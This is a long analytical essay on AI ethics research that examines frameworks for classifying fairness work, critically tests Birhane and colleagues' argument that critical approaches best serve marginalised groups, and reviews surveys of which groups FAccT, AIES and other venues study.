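Mitra (2026), in *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices*, uses only two categories, the liberal frame and the critical frame. IR stands for information retrieval, the research behind search engines and recommendation systems. In his terms, researchers in the liberal frame want a system with good properties, such as fairness or transparency, and look for algorithms that provide them. Researchers in the critical frame want a society without domination. They may improve a system, but they may also refuse to build it, create a public alternative or organise a protest.

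Suppose an image search for "CEO" returns mostly white men. A liberal researcher would adjust the ranking so that more women and people of colour appear. Mitra suggests the search engine could instead use part of the page to teach users how society has erased and undervalued those groups' work.

He also criticizes an idea from a paper he co-wrote in 2020, that equally relevant items should get equal exposure. Two articles about the US civil rights movement could be equally relevant to a search even if one takes a white supremacist view, and he thinks they clearly do not deserve equal exposure. He thinks communities should help settle such questions, because otherwise the search engine company alone would decide which speech is acceptable.

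Mitra's division captures a real disagreement about goals, and it usefully avoids treating philosophy as a political position. However, each frame combines many beliefs, and many people hold only some of them. The critical frame includes anti-capitalism, abolitionism and the view that knowledge is a social construction. A statistician can oppose racial domination and still think that police records are simply wrong about who committed a crime. Iason Gabriel, the Rawlsian described earlier, starts from individual liberties, which Mitra associates with the liberal frame, but his goal is a just society.

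Mitra recognises that the reality is more complicated and that much fairness research has roots in critical scholarship. But he wants a single critical approach for the whole study of information, not coexisting frames, so his two categories are better understood as describing the change he hopes for than the field as it is.

### A hard case: feminist philosophy and fairness metrics

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (2022), which appeared in the same month that Birhane and colleagues presented their paper, is difficult to place in any of these schemes. Kasirzadeh argues that fairness metrics mostly come from ideals of distributive justice, which concern who should get how much of something, such as loans or university places. She contrasts these ideals with the work of Iris Marion Young, a feminist political philosopher who thought that focusing on distribution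 hides the processes that put people in unequal positions.

Kasirzadeh's example is a loan applicant called Mandy. Suppose a bank rejects someone like her because she has no savings. Her landlord has raised the rent to the market rate, her employer has moved her shifts to hours when no nursery is open, and the bank has applied the same threshold to everyone. None of them has broken a rule or meant to harm her. But if their actions together leave a large group exposed to poverty or domination while others benefit, Young would call it a structural injustice. A metric that compares the bank's approval rates might show nothing wrong, because the bank has no data on the landlord or the nursery.

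Kasirzadeh treats structural and distributive justice as complements and proposes a "responsible algorithmic fairness" that would account for both. She does not conclude that researchers should give up metrics.

Her paper fits different categories depending on which of Birhane and colleagues' descriptions one uses. It is philosophical if that means work by philosophers. It fits awkwardly if that means work grounded in the Western canon, as their abstract says, because feminist philosophers have spent decades criticising that canon. Judged by its aim, it is critical. It would also be critical on Waelen's account, as would nearly all other work in AI ethics.

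The table applies the other schemes' definitions to Kasirzadeh's paper and some other work. Most of the classifications are inferences, because the people who devised the schemes did not classify these examples.

| Work | Computational, philosophical or critical? | Ethics *and*, *in* or *of* AI? | Liberal or critical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new fairness metric tested on COMPAS data | Computational | *In* | Liberal |
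| A company's list of principles | Philosophical | *And* | Liberal |
| Fogliato and colleagues on arrest records | Computational and critical | Mainly *of* | Critical in its concerns, less so in its method |
| Kasirzadeh on structural injustice | Philosophical and critical | *In* and *of* | Mostly critical, but keeps the metrics |
| The algorithm that scores judges | Computational and critical | No clear place | Critical |

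The schemes easily classify the metric and the list of principles, but almost anyone could do that without them. The other work is harder to classify, for different reasons. Kasirzadeh's paper fits both categories, as ethics *in* AI where it gives designers better concepts and as ethics *of* AI where it examines the society in which a bank lends. The judges' score uses ordinary machine learning to make a political point, which Ratti's definitions do not really allow for.

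Vocabulary doesn't reliably distinguish the approaches either. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) responds to Kasirzadeh's claim that algorithmic fairness does not at present accommodate structural injustice. It argues that fairness metrics are supposed to capture structural injustices, but it defines these as departures from a pattern that justice requires, such as equal outcomes for everyone. It also considers only what a decision-making system's data can show, which again leaves out Mandy's landlord. Kasirzadeh and her critics therefore use "structural injustice" to mean different things. Kasirzadeh also later co-wrote Tang and colleagues' largely computational proposal to measure social determinants.

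Her 2022 paper was one of several exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society* (2022) describes AI bias in healthcare as a structural injustice, and *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination* (2022) examines what structural theories of racism imply for algorithms that discriminate without information about race. Both appeared in the journal *Feminist Philosophy Quarterly*. At FAccT, a computer science conference, Naudts (2024) presented a theory of digital justice based on Young's work. Mühlhoff's manifesto calls for AI ethics to ally with social philosophy and critical theories.

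### What the three labels are good for

The division is most useful as a set of questions to ask about a single project. Has anyone measured what the system does to different groups? Has anyone defended the standard used to judge the results? Has anyone asked who gains power from the system, and whether it should exist? Many papers that use the COMPAS data answer only the first question, and a reviewer who asked all three would quickly notice the gap.

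The labels are misleading when people treat them as rival camps. People then blame a philosopher who writes about Young's theory for what colleagues write about superintelligence, and they see a statistician who exposes bias in arrest records as an ally of the company that sells the risk score. The labels can also make people think that funding one approach must take money from the others, although a critical study of a court may need a good statistician.

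The largest risk is that the claim that critical work serves marginalised groups best becomes circular. Birhane and colleagues define critical work partly by what it challenges. If a study counts as critical because it successfully challenges unequal power, the claim is true almost by definition, and no evidence could show otherwise. To compare the approaches fairly, researchers would have to classify each study by its research questions before looking at who benefited. They would also need a rule for sharing credit when a study belongs to two approaches.

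## Why are critical approaches said to serve marginalised groups better, and does the argument hold?

Birhane and colleagues never set out their case for the comparative claim as a formal argument, but its steps are fairly easy to reconstruct:

1. AI systems do most of their harm to marginalised groups.
2. The causes of that harm are mostly structural. They lie in institutions and unequal power, and not only in the faults of a particular system.
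3. Abstract methods, whether mathematical or philosophical, leave those causes out.
4. Work that names the causes and the groups harmed is more likely to bring about change that helps those groups.
5. So critical work serves marginalised groups best.

The standard of success comes partly from Pratyusha Kalluri, an AI researcher whose 2020 article in *Nature* was titled "Don't ask if artificial intelligence is good or fair, ask how it shifts power". According to Birhane and colleagues, Kalluri argues that genuine ethical work improves the material conditions of the most marginalised people and moves power from the most powerful to the least. A change can achieve one of these aims without the other. A welfare office that raises every claimant's payment by £20 a week improves their lives but gives them no more say over how it treats them. Giving a claimant a seat on its board instead would give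 claimants some power but, at first, no extra money.

### How well supported is each step?

The claim about who suffers has the most evidence. Studies of face analysis, welfare decisions and search engines found that people with little power fared worst. The pattern seems to extend beyond the software. *Expert Assessment* (2025) describes a disconnect between the people who benefit from AI and those who bear its environmental harms, and calls the resulting distance a "cognitive buffer" for developers. University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) discusses scholars who draw on African feminist ethics and point out that the mines and e-waste sites linked to AI often displace or harm women farmers and caregivers.

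However, a group can suffer disproportionately without suffering most of the harm. Suppose a minority makes up a tenth of a bank's customers, and a faulty fraud filter freezes the accounts of 3 per cent of the minority and 1 per cent of everyone else. Members of the minority are three times as likely to have their accounts frozen, yet three-quarters of the frozen accounts belong to other people. Birhane and colleagues usually write of disproportionate harm, which is the better-supported claim and is enough for their argument.

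The claim about structural causes is also plausible. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a hypothetical bank whose algorithm lends less often to an ethnic minority. The gap disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history, but the minority does badly on these measures because of discrimination at school, in housing and at work. Nobody at the bank could find this cause by inspecting the algorithm.

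Ruha Benjamin made a similar point about the US health algorithm that passed over many Black patients. According to *Precision justice*, she wanted tools that evaluate how institutions produce risk, so that the public can hold them accountable, instead of tools that score individuals. But the algorithm also used cost as the measure of need, a fault that an engineer could correct. Structural and technical causes often work together like this. The claim that structural causes are usually present is therefore safer than the claim that they usually matter most.

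The complaint that abstract methods leave out these causes is true of many papers that propose a fairer COMPAS. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* similarly objects that people treat documented harms as technical imperfections rather than structural injustices. Many researchers do this, but abstraction does not require it. Chouldechova's formula for false positive rates is highly abstract, yet it traces the gap in those rates between Black and white defendants to their different rates of rearrest. The formula cannot explain why rearrest rates differ, but a historian of policing can use it to identify that difference as the one to explain.

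The argument then depends on whether naming causes and groups leads to change, and this is its weakest part. Birhane and colleagues write that critical approaches "are likely to bring about actionable change", but they do not compare what happened after critical, computational and philosophical studies. The claim still seems plausible, because a lawyer could find a client, and a journalist a story, in a report that a county's software wrongly flags Black women, but not in a proof about groups A and B.

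A structural diagnosis can also leave people unsure how to act on it. The philosopher Maeve McKeown distinguishes kinds of structural injustice by whether anybody has the power to end them, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) applies her distinction to the tests researchers use to compare AI systems. In deliberate injustice, powerful people maintain unjust conditions for their own gain. In avoidable injustice, they could change the conditions but have not, and *The Benchmark Trap* puts the injustices of AI testing in this category. In both cases, a critic who names the cause can also name someone to put pressure on. Naming the cause seems less useful to a tenant like Kasirzadeh's Mandy, whose landlord, employer and bank each follow the rules.

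Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, notes that philosophers who criticise structural power regularly struggle to explain how change would come about and who is responsible for it. He thinks the problem is less severe for algorithms. Nobody can change a language by decree, but Mark Zuckerberg could decide to alter Facebook's News Feed to reduce the spread of polarising material. This helps Birhane and colleagues' case because a critic of an AI system can often find someone able to act, though it helps less when the cause of the harm lies in housing or schools.

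Critical theorists have themselves asked for more than a diagnosis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory* draws three requirements from Max Horkheimer's definition. A critical theory must explain what is wrong with society, identify who can change it, and provide both clear norms for criticism and achievable goals. A study that names a cause and a harmed group offers some explanation, but it may not address the other two requirements.

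### Does the conclusion follow?

Even if naming causes makes change more likely, someone still has to remove them. The manager of the imagined bank may accept that discrimination in schools and housing explains why minority applicants look like worse risks. She cannot repair the schools, but she still has to decide whom to lend to. She might lower the threshold for some applicants, offer smaller loans or leave the algorithm unchanged. The structural explanation gives her a reason to look for alternatives, but she also needs estimates of who would repay and an argument about what the bank owes to people whom others have wronged.

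A partial remedy available now may also help people more than a structural one that comes later or never. Birhane and colleagues discuss a paper by Rodolfa and co-authors, who worked with the Los Angeles City Attorney's office on a model that predicts who is likely to be arrested again. The office would use the predictions to prepare social services for those people, not to jail them. Birhane and colleagues recognise the good intention and a "healthy discussion on equity", but still label the paper "inadequate". They say it hardly considers how the system looks to someone who has been arrested, and that such modelling inside an unjust justice system "risks becoming anti-Black".

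Suppose a service of this kind prevents 20 arrests a year, starting now. A campaign to replace prosecution with treatment has a one in five chance of success and, if it succeeds, would prevent 300 arrests a year, starting in ten years. Over 20 years, the service would prevent 400 arrests and the campaign, on average, 600. Ideally, the city would have both, but a critic could worry that the service makes the courts look humane and so weakens the campaign.

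Whether the city is better off with the service depends on how much the service weakens the campaign. If it halves the campaign's chance of success, the two together still prevent about 700 arrests, ignoring any overlap, which is more than the campaign would prevent alone. If it cuts the chance to one in twenty, the total falls to 550, and the city would have done better without the service. Birhane and colleagues don't estimate this effect, so they cannot show that the partial remedy is worse. Someone facing arrest this year also has good reason to prefer help this year, even if the campaign alone would prevent more arrests on average in the long run.

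The argument also ends with a ranking of three approaches, although it consists mostly of criticisms of two. Faults in those two do not show that the third is better. Critical work may have failings too, such as recommending changes that nobody can make or misjudging what a group wants. Ranking the approaches requires counting these failings as well, and then comparing what each approach achieves for the same effort.

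Birhane and colleagues close with a more modest recommendation, that all AI ethics work should pay attention to structural factors and to harms that already exist. The evidence about who suffers and why supports this quite well. A statistician or a moral philosopher could follow the advice within their own field, without believing that critical work is best.

### When is power justified?

The argument also has a moral gap, because asking who gains and who loses power through a system does not settle who should have it. Lazar (2024) writes in *Automatic Authorities*, "Power is everywhere, and is not necessarily bad." Judges have power over violent defendants, and teachers have power over bullies. In his lecture on the algorithmic city, Lazar complains that in much critical writing, naming power is considered enough to criticise it, and trying to separate permissible from impermissible power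 is "anathema".

For Lazar, one party has power over another if it can substantially affect the other's prospects, options, beliefs or desires. This power is more significant when its effects are larger, when it reaches into more of a person's life, or when one party holds it over many people. COMPAS is an example of power over many people. Before such tools, people could influence bail decisions across many parts of the United States only through legislatures and courts, but the head of Northpointe could do it by choosing one definition of fairness over another.

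Lazar thinks the critics are right to be suspicious of power, and he gives three reasons. People subject to someone's power risk wrongful interference, which threatens their freedom. Even if that person treats them kindly, they stand lower in a hierarchy and so are not social equals. And if a few people set the terms on which everyone else lives, the community does not govern itself.

These objections concern the fact that someone has power at all, so good results do not fully answer them, even under a benevolent dictator. Lazar therefore sets three standards. People must use power for justified ends ("what"). They must use it through proper procedures ("how"), which usually means treating like cases alike, explaining decisions and letting those affected contest them. And they must have the right to hold it ("who"). For governing power, that right must come from the community they govern,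 through democratic procedures.

An example from content moderation shows what these standards add to Kalluri's question. Suppose a social network's filter keeps deleting posts in which Black users quote the racist abuse they received. After protests, the company lets a panel of Black users decide which posts about race to remove. This moves power from a large company to members of a marginalised group, so judged by Kalluri's question, it looks like an improvement.

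Lazar would ask whether the panel's decisions reduce abuse without silencing people who have done nothing wrong. He would also ask whether the panel publishes its rules, applies them consistently and hears appeals, and whether the users whose posts it judges had any part in choosing its members. If the panel secretly deletes posts by Black users who criticise it, it wrongs people who have even less power than its members do, and having taken its power from a rich company would not excuse this.

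Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's content decisions, meets only some of the standards. Lazar considers its procedures impeccable and its decisions often reasonable, but he thinks it lacks the authority to govern because Facebook decided on its own to create it. A critic who asked only whether Facebook had given up some power might have missed this problem.

Sometimes a company can protect vulnerable people by taking more control. In its virtual world Horizons, Meta put a four-foot boundary around each user's avatar to prevent virtual sexual assault. This gave Meta more control over how everyone may move, but it also reduced harassers' power over their targets, so Kalluri's question has two opposing answers here. Lazar argues that some power of this kind is morally necessary, because platforms that fail to govern relations between users let the strong prey on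 the weak. He would still ask what gives Meta the right to set the rule.

The slogan also leaves unclear who should receive the power. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025), a guide for companies' product teams, quotes Kalluri's slogan and recommends shifting power towards users. This makes sense for a social network. But the user of a hiring program is usually an employer, and giving the employer more control might leave job applicants worse off.

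Critical scholars have a good reply to part of this. The philosopher Renée Jørgensen (2023), commenting on Lazar's lectures in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, suggests that Lazar is wrong to begin with the people who govern. She would begin with the governed and ask which options they need to avoid oppression. Feminist philosophers such as Iris Marion Young and Susan Okin have done this for decades, and so did Charles Mills in his work on race.

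This approach has the advantage of catching exclusions that involve no threat or ban. Well into the 1880s, American law kept many married women from holding property or bank accounts in their own names by treating a wife as part of her husband's legal person. No official had to stop a wife from opening an account, because the law gave her no way to do so. Jørgensen also points out that power can be diffuse. In a case like Mandy's, there is still an injustice even if there is no ruler whose right to rule anyone could question.

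Lazar acknowledges that social structures help determine who has power over whom, but he reserves the word "power" for relations between agents. Jørgensen shows why his three standards are not enough for the structural injustices that most concern Birhane and colleagues. However, her reply does not justify the slogan as it stands, because she also needs a standard for judging shifts of power, namely which options everyone is entitled to.

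### Can critics of universal principles call oppression wrong?

A claim about what everyone is entitled to sounds like a universal principle, and Birhane and colleagues doubt that searching for universal principles suits AI ethics. Their critics can therefore ask on what grounds they call oppression wrong. If moral standards belong to particular cultures and histories, people who defend ranking by sex or caste could reply that they are following their own society's standards.

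*GRACE*, a journal edited by Stanford students, published a version of this objection in a debate about the relational ethics in Birhane's 2021 paper. In *Against Relationality*, St Johns criticises the importance Birhane gives to the lived experience of marginalised people. She traces the idea to the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey and points out that reactionaries have used it too. In 1922 Ernst Jünger, who despised liberal democracy, published a book about war as an inner experience.

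St Johns argues that making experience the main basis of ethics leads to relativism, because different groups have competing experiences and interests and there is no further standard for choosing between them. In her view, a movement for emancipation needs to be able to say that some actions are always wrong. She adds that ubuntu, one of the traditions Birhane draws on, comes with strong beliefs in patriarchy and natural hierarchy. She also objects that rejecting statistics would hide injustice, because without them nobody could show that Black women have the highest rate of pregnancy complications.

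The point about Jünger is a good one, because a police officer has lived experience, just as the person he arrests does, so experience alone cannot settle whose side to take. The point about statistics is less fair to Birhane, who accepts that technical work can be part of the remedy. Bayrau and Chinganga, in *Introduction to GRACE's Discussion of Abeba Birhane's "Algorithmic Injustice"*, read her as asking for a healthy scepticism towards Western rationality rather than its removal. They describe themselves as African scientists who find her analysis highly persuasive, but they also say that they benefit from Bayesian methods and struggle to separate relational ethics from the rationality she criticises.

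Kwak and Stefflbauer, in *Analytic Relationality and the Relational Ethics of the Global South*, defend Birhane more fully. They accept that people have used ubuntu to justify patriarchy, but note that Afro-feminist thinkers are now combining it with feminism. They mainly criticise the assumption in much Western moral philosophy that everyone takes part in moral life as an equal. In practice, they argue, powerful people in politics, law, universities and journalism supply most of the concepts a society uses to discuss right and wrong. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls the exclusion of other people from shaping these concepts "hermeneutical marginalisation". Her best-known example of the resulting injustice is sexual harassment, which women suffered long before they had a shared name for it.

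This is a serious criticism of how societies arrive at their moral standards, but it also relies on a moral standard. Unequal treatment is unjust only if the people who receive it deserve equal treatment. Kwak and Stefflbauer conclude that both kinds of ethics have a place, and they credit the analytic kind with clear definitions of terms such as "harm" and "responsibility".

### Situated knowledge and immanent critique

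Feminist philosophers of science have a better answer to the charge that lived experience leads to relativism. In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, Harding (1993) argues that a belief tied to someone's social position can be knowledge, while the conventional view holds that it can only be an opinion. She quotes Donna Haraway, whose 1988 essay *Situated Knowledges* treats all knowledge as the product of a time and place but keeps a "no-nonsense commitment to faithful accounts of a 'real' world".

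A welfare claimant might know, for example, that an appeal requires a letter that the office takes six weeks to send, although the deadline is four weeks. A manager who has never had to appeal may not know this. The claimant noticed the problem because of her position, but it exists whether or not people notice it, and anyone can check the form and the dates. Lived experience is evidence here, much as a survey would be. Jünger's experience was also evidence of what the trenches were like, but it did not make his politics right.

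Situated knowledge therefore offers a reply to relativism about facts, but it doesn't establish whether the impossible deadline is unjust. To answer that question, the Frankfurt School uses immanent critique, which judges a society by its own standards. If a welfare office promises to help people in need and to hear their appeals, it breaks its own promise when nobody can appeal in time. A critic can say so without first proving a principle that holds for all times and places.

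*Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving* (2024) applies immanent critique to AI ethics. It builds on the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi and presents the method as a way to avoid both universalism and relativism. On this view, a practice creates expectations as it develops, and the critic compares them with what happens. The African feminists whom the University of Cape Town discusses do something similar with ubuntu. They keep its commitment to care and interdependence but use it to criticise the unequal burdens that women carry, so that ubuntu means more than communal harmony.

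One difficulty is that some societies never promise equality. The apartheid government in South Africa openly ranked people by race, so a critic could not simply accuse it of breaking a promise to treat them as equals. Jaeggi's version partly answers this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)* (2023), she sees social progress as a learning process in which people respond to problems, contradictions and crises in their own way of life. Apartheid had many of these, since its economy relied on the workers it tried to exclude. But a government can resolve such a contradiction by becoming more brutal, and the critic needs some reason to call that a step backwards.

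That reason probably has to be a principle that applies beyond one society, such as the wrongness of dominating other people. Many critical theorists accept this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant's ideal of autonomy runs throughout the Frankfurt School's work on emancipation, and the school's current members include Rainer Forst, who bases his political theory on Kant. So a critical scholar can hold that domination is wrong everywhere and still think philosophers are poor at recognising it from a distance. Birhane and colleagues need at least that much universalism for "benefiting" people at the margins to mean the same thing in Nairobi as in Florida.

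## How much attention does AI ethics research pay to marginalised groups?

It is fairly easy to check whether researchers write about marginalised groups, but hard to measure whether their research benefits those groups. Birhane and colleagues checked the papers from FAccT and AIES, the two main AI ethics conferences. They collected all 535 papers published there from 2018 to 2021 and analysed 526 of them. About 320 came from AIES and the rest from FAccT.

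### The 526-paper survey

The annotators read each paper's abstract, introduction, and conclusion or discussion. They then labelled it on up to three measures:

- Concreteness. A "concrete" paper discusses ethics in connection with an existing technology, particular people or a specific setting. An "abstract" one relies on universal principles, thought experiments or mathematics without such a context.
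- Disparity. This records how seriously a paper deals with unequal harm. In a "strong" paper it is the main subject, in a "medium" one a substantial part, and in a "weak" one little more than a mention. An "agnostic" paper mentions no effects on people at all. "Inadequate" papers are those the annotators considered naive, ill-advised or opposed to equity.
- Explicitness. If a paper is strong, medium or weak, the annotators also recorded whether it names the groups affected ("explicit") or only implies them ("implicit").

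A proof that two fairness metrics conflict for any groups A and B would be abstract, and would address harm only implicitly, if at all. Buolamwini and Gebru's study of how face analysis programs fail darker-skinned women would presumably be concrete, strong and explicit.

Two people independently labelled 91 per cent of the papers. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.93 for concreteness, 0.91 for disparity and 0.92 for explicitness. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, so these values are very high for such subjective questions. However, the team had written the guidelines together, so the scores show only that its members applied their own scheme consistently. Outsiders might have labelled the papers differently.

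Just over half of the papers were concrete, and the share rose from 41 per cent in 2018 to 59 per cent in 2021. Most papers, however, paid little attention to unequal harm. Over the whole period, 40 per cent were agnostic, meaning they did not mention it, and 31 per cent were weak, meaning they mentioned it only briefly. This also improved, as agnostic papers fell from 61 to 29 per cent and medium or strong papers rose from 12 to 37 per cent. Most weak papers did not name the groups affected, while 76 per cent of medium papers and 89 per cent of strong ones did. Race and gender came up far more often than anything else.

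### The two conferences changed differently

The combined figures hide a large difference between the conferences. The table gives percentages, with the number of papers in brackets.

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete, AIES | 38% (31) | 51% (35) | 32% (23) | 64% (63) |
| Concrete, FAccT | 56% (9) | 49% (20) | 68% (47) | 54% (44) |
| Agnostic, AIES | 70% (57) | 61% (42) | 39% (28) | 34% (34) |
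| Agnostic, FAccT | 12% (2) | 32% (13) | 28% (19) | 22% (18) |

The share of concrete papers at AIES was much higher at the end of the survey period than at the start, while at FAccT it was slightly lower. The AIES share was lower in 2020 than in 2018, then doubled in a single year.

The fall in agnostic papers at AIES is more convincing because it continued every year. FAccT's agnostic share rose from 12 to 22 per cent, but the first figure was two papers out of 16, and one more would have raised it to 19 per cent. From 2019 onwards, when FAccT had more papers, its agnostic share fell too.

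FAccT also grew about fivefold over the period. Because it started with a much smaller share of agnostic papers, its growth would have lowered the combined share from 61 to about 44 per cent even if each conference had kept its 2018 rate. Part of the apparent change in the field therefore comes from the growth of a conference that already paid more attention to harm.

### What the labels measure

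Reading only the beginning and end of a paper can make its attention to marginalised groups look smaller or larger than it is. A reader might miss error rates for Black women that appear only in the results section, or be misled by an introduction that cites COMPAS to show that the topic matters when the rest of the paper is about an optimisation problem. The second error seems more likely, because technical authors usually explain in the introduction why society should care, so the survey may overstate how much attention marginalised groups received.

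Some papers did not fit the scheme at all. One examined which behaviour China's Social Credit System rewards and punishes. The annotators found it compelling but could not translate it into what they called a traditional "fairness" template. A scheme for finding unequal effects on groups can miss research on a state's power over everyone.

Agnostic papers are also not necessarily bad. *A multidomain relational framework to guide institutional AI research and adoption* (Straub et al., 2023) cites the survey as evidence that the two conferences focus too narrowly, but it also says that researchers in different fields will naturally study different things. It argues that problems arise when those researchers fail to connect their work. By that standard, a paper on copyright could be good without discussing race, provided that others could connect it to the question of whose work companies take.

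The "inadequate" label is the most debatable because it is a moral judgement. The annotators added it partway through, after noticing recurring problems. One paper with this label, by Kannan and co-authors, models the later effects of affirmative action in college admissions. Kannan and co-authors state in their limitations section that the approach does not account for "past inequity". Birhane and colleagues object that this separates current policy from its unjust history, and that people are likely to use such work to support racism.

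They also say that Kannan and co-authors assume past inequity is irrelevant to affirmative action today. But researchers can leave something out of a model without thinking it doesn't matter. A college deciding whether to keep affirmative action might want to know its later effects, and could learn about the history from other sources. The critics could reply that colleges rarely do this, and that people tend to remember a numerical result but forget its caveats. Reasonable people could disagree about this paper, even if two members of the same team repeatedly gave it the same label.

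The survey also cannot test the comparative claim, because Birhane and colleagues did not sort the papers into the three approaches. Many of the strong papers could be by statisticians measuring racial disparities, and some of the abstract ones could be critical essays on power. Sorting the papers would have shown only in which approach researchers write most about marginalised groups, and a group can receive a lot of attention without benefiting.

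### A conference mostly about fairness

*Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain et al., 2022), presented at the same conference, also studied FAccT's first four years. It classified 224 papers, including some short abstracts, by one or more topics. Fairness appeared in 69 per cent of them, while accountability and transparency each appeared in 26 per cent. Most of the fairness papers were about differences in outcomes between social groups. Few examined procedures, such as whether someone can contest a decision.

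This helps explain why critics were still disappointed with FAccT even though few of its papers were agnostic. Its researchers constantly discussed unequal outcomes, but often without collecting information about the people affected. Only 23 of the 224 papers used original empirical data. Another 75 used existing datasets, most often Adult Income (14 papers), COMPAS (13) and German Credit (8). A researcher can quickly test a new metric on all three and report results by race or sex without learning anything new about a court or a bank.

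Laufer and colleagues also sent a questionnaire to 918 people connected with the conference. Several of the 60 who replied complained about insularity, including a failure to "address actual problems with impacted communities", and some wanted more work on power and capitalism. But one objected to research done through "a specific ideological prism", and another had heard people speak of engineers with open disdain. The response rate was only 6.5 per cent, so it is unclear how common each view was.

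Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) reports that FAccT and AIES had published 1,775 papers by July 2025, more than three times as many as Birhane and colleagues analysed. Later reviews use different measures, so they can't show whether the improvement up to 2021 continued, but they give more detail about which groups researchers study.

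### Which groups do researchers study?

In the review of 189 papers on AI bias described earlier, Ghosh and Wilson recorded which kinds of bias each paper examined.

| Kind of bias | Papers, out of 189 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 151 | 79.9% |
| Race or ethnicity | 57 | 30.2% |
| Age | 39 | 20.6% |
| Religion | 36 | 19.1% |
| Nationality | 25 | 13.2% |

Gender deserves attention because women are marginalised in many settings, but 138 of the 151 papers on gender considered only men and women. Many of their authors acknowledged this limitation and explained that the standard datasets had no other labels. Some also said that they used gender as an example and that their methods should work for other groups, which can be a risky assumption. For example, a method that balances "he" and "she" in sentences about doctors may not help someone who stutters when speaking to a voice assistant.

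Only 34 papers looked at gender and race together, the combination that Crenshaw wrote about decades earlier. Ghosh and Wilson found just a few papers on caste, stuttering or less common dialects. They worry that developers will make systems fairer to women in general while leaving other marginalised people, including many women, no better off.

They mostly searched conferences on language technology and machine learning, and only 19 of the 727 papers they screened came from FAccT. They also searched for particular words in titles and abstracts, and so missed a well-known study of how image generators depict South Asia. The preference for gender is probably real, but these percentages don't describe AI ethics as a whole.

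Researchers can also use the vocabulary of justice without saying what they mean by it. *A Systematic Literature Review on Equity and Technology in HCI and Fairness* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) covers 202 papers that used "equity" or "inequity" in the title, abstract or keywords. Of these, 141 came from human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use technology, and 61 came from conferences on fairness and AI ethics. Fewer than five such papers appeared a year before 2018, and numbers then rose quickly.

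Only 54 of the 202 papers defined equity, with a higher share at the fairness conferences (40 per cent) than in HCI (21 per cent). The definitions conflicted. Some researchers meant giving more to people with greater needs, others meant rewarding people in proportion to their contribution, and others meant equality. A promise of "equity" for marginalised groups could therefore mean any of the three. Suppose a charity has 100 food parcels for two districts of equal size, one much poorer than the other. On the first definition, the poorer district should get most of the parcels. On the second, the split might depend on how many volunteers each district supplied, and on the third, each should get 50.

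The two communities also use different methods. Kim and colleagues found that 76 per cent of the HCI papers used qualitative methods such as interviews, compared with about a quarter of the fairness papers, which were mostly quantitative or theoretical. Only six of more than 800 researchers had published in both communities. Fairness researchers could therefore be guessing what disabled users need, unaware that HCI researchers are already interviewing those users.

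Even researchers who study a particular marginalised group may look for the causes of harm only in the data. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (Smith, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared 91 empirical papers on generative AI and Black communities with 28 news articles, opinion pieces and reports. The articles, opinion pieces and reports traced harm to historical and systemic forces, while the research papers concentrated on detecting bias, usually attributed it to the dataset and recommended technical changes. The study shares a co-author, Christopher Dancy, with the 2022 survey by Birhane and colleagues.

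Some of this contrast arises because Smith and colleagues searched computing publications and left out the social sciences and humanities, where scholars are more likely to write about history. Opinion writers are also freer to blame institutions than researchers reporting an experiment are. The finding is still relevant to AI ethics because developers who want to fix a language model are more likely to read the computing papers.

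### How often do papers name Black communities?

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) is the largest recent count, covering 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. A language model classified 4,226 of the papers as AI ethics and 2,182 as AI safety, based on their titles and abstracts. Ethics here means research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups. Safety means research on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems to prevent misuse, loss of control or catastrophe.

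| | Ethics papers (4,226) | Safety papers (2,182) |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 77.8% | 11.3% |
| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | 77 papers (1.8%) | 0 |
| Use data from research participants | 9.8% | 1.1% |
| Audit a system | 4.9% | 0.4% |

Most of the ethics papers mentioned harm to someone, but each year only 1.1 to 2.3 per cent specified in the abstract that the people harmed were Black. Of the 254 papers in which race was an important topic, more than half referred only to racial or ethnic minorities in general.

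The 1.8 per cent is not comparable with the 2022 survey's figures on naming groups, because it concerns one group, covers only titles and abstracts, and comes from a sample that includes many privacy papers from machine learning conferences. At the three specialist ethics conferences in the sample, about 3 per cent of ethics papers named Black communities, compared with about 1.2 per cent elsewhere. A human check found that the model had missed some abstracts, such as those mentioning "dark-skinned patients", so the true figures are somewhat higher.

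Silva's topic categories also give a rough idea of how much critical work there is. Fairness and discrimination account for 42 per cent of the ethics papers. "Participation and power", which covers community-led design, the labour behind datasets, and decolonial or Global South perspectives, accounts for 4.6 per cent. That figure doesn't include all critical work, since some papers would fall under other headings, such as surveillance or audits, but it suggests that the work Birhane and colleagues consider most promising is still a small part of the field.

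Of the 77 papers that named Black communities, 21 per cent drew on research participants and 14 per cent on audits, at least twice the rates for ethics papers in general. This fits the view that papers that name a group tend to do more concrete research, although researchers who interview Black patients will naturally name them.

### Ethics and safety papers

The zero for safety papers partly follows from the definitions. The model had to classify papers on social bias in language models as ethics unless they treated bias mainly as a safety problem. Silva acknowledges this and adds a check that does not depend on the classification. Of the 254 papers about race, only three described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Several of the others found that safety measures, such as filters for toxic language, worked badly for speakers of African American English.

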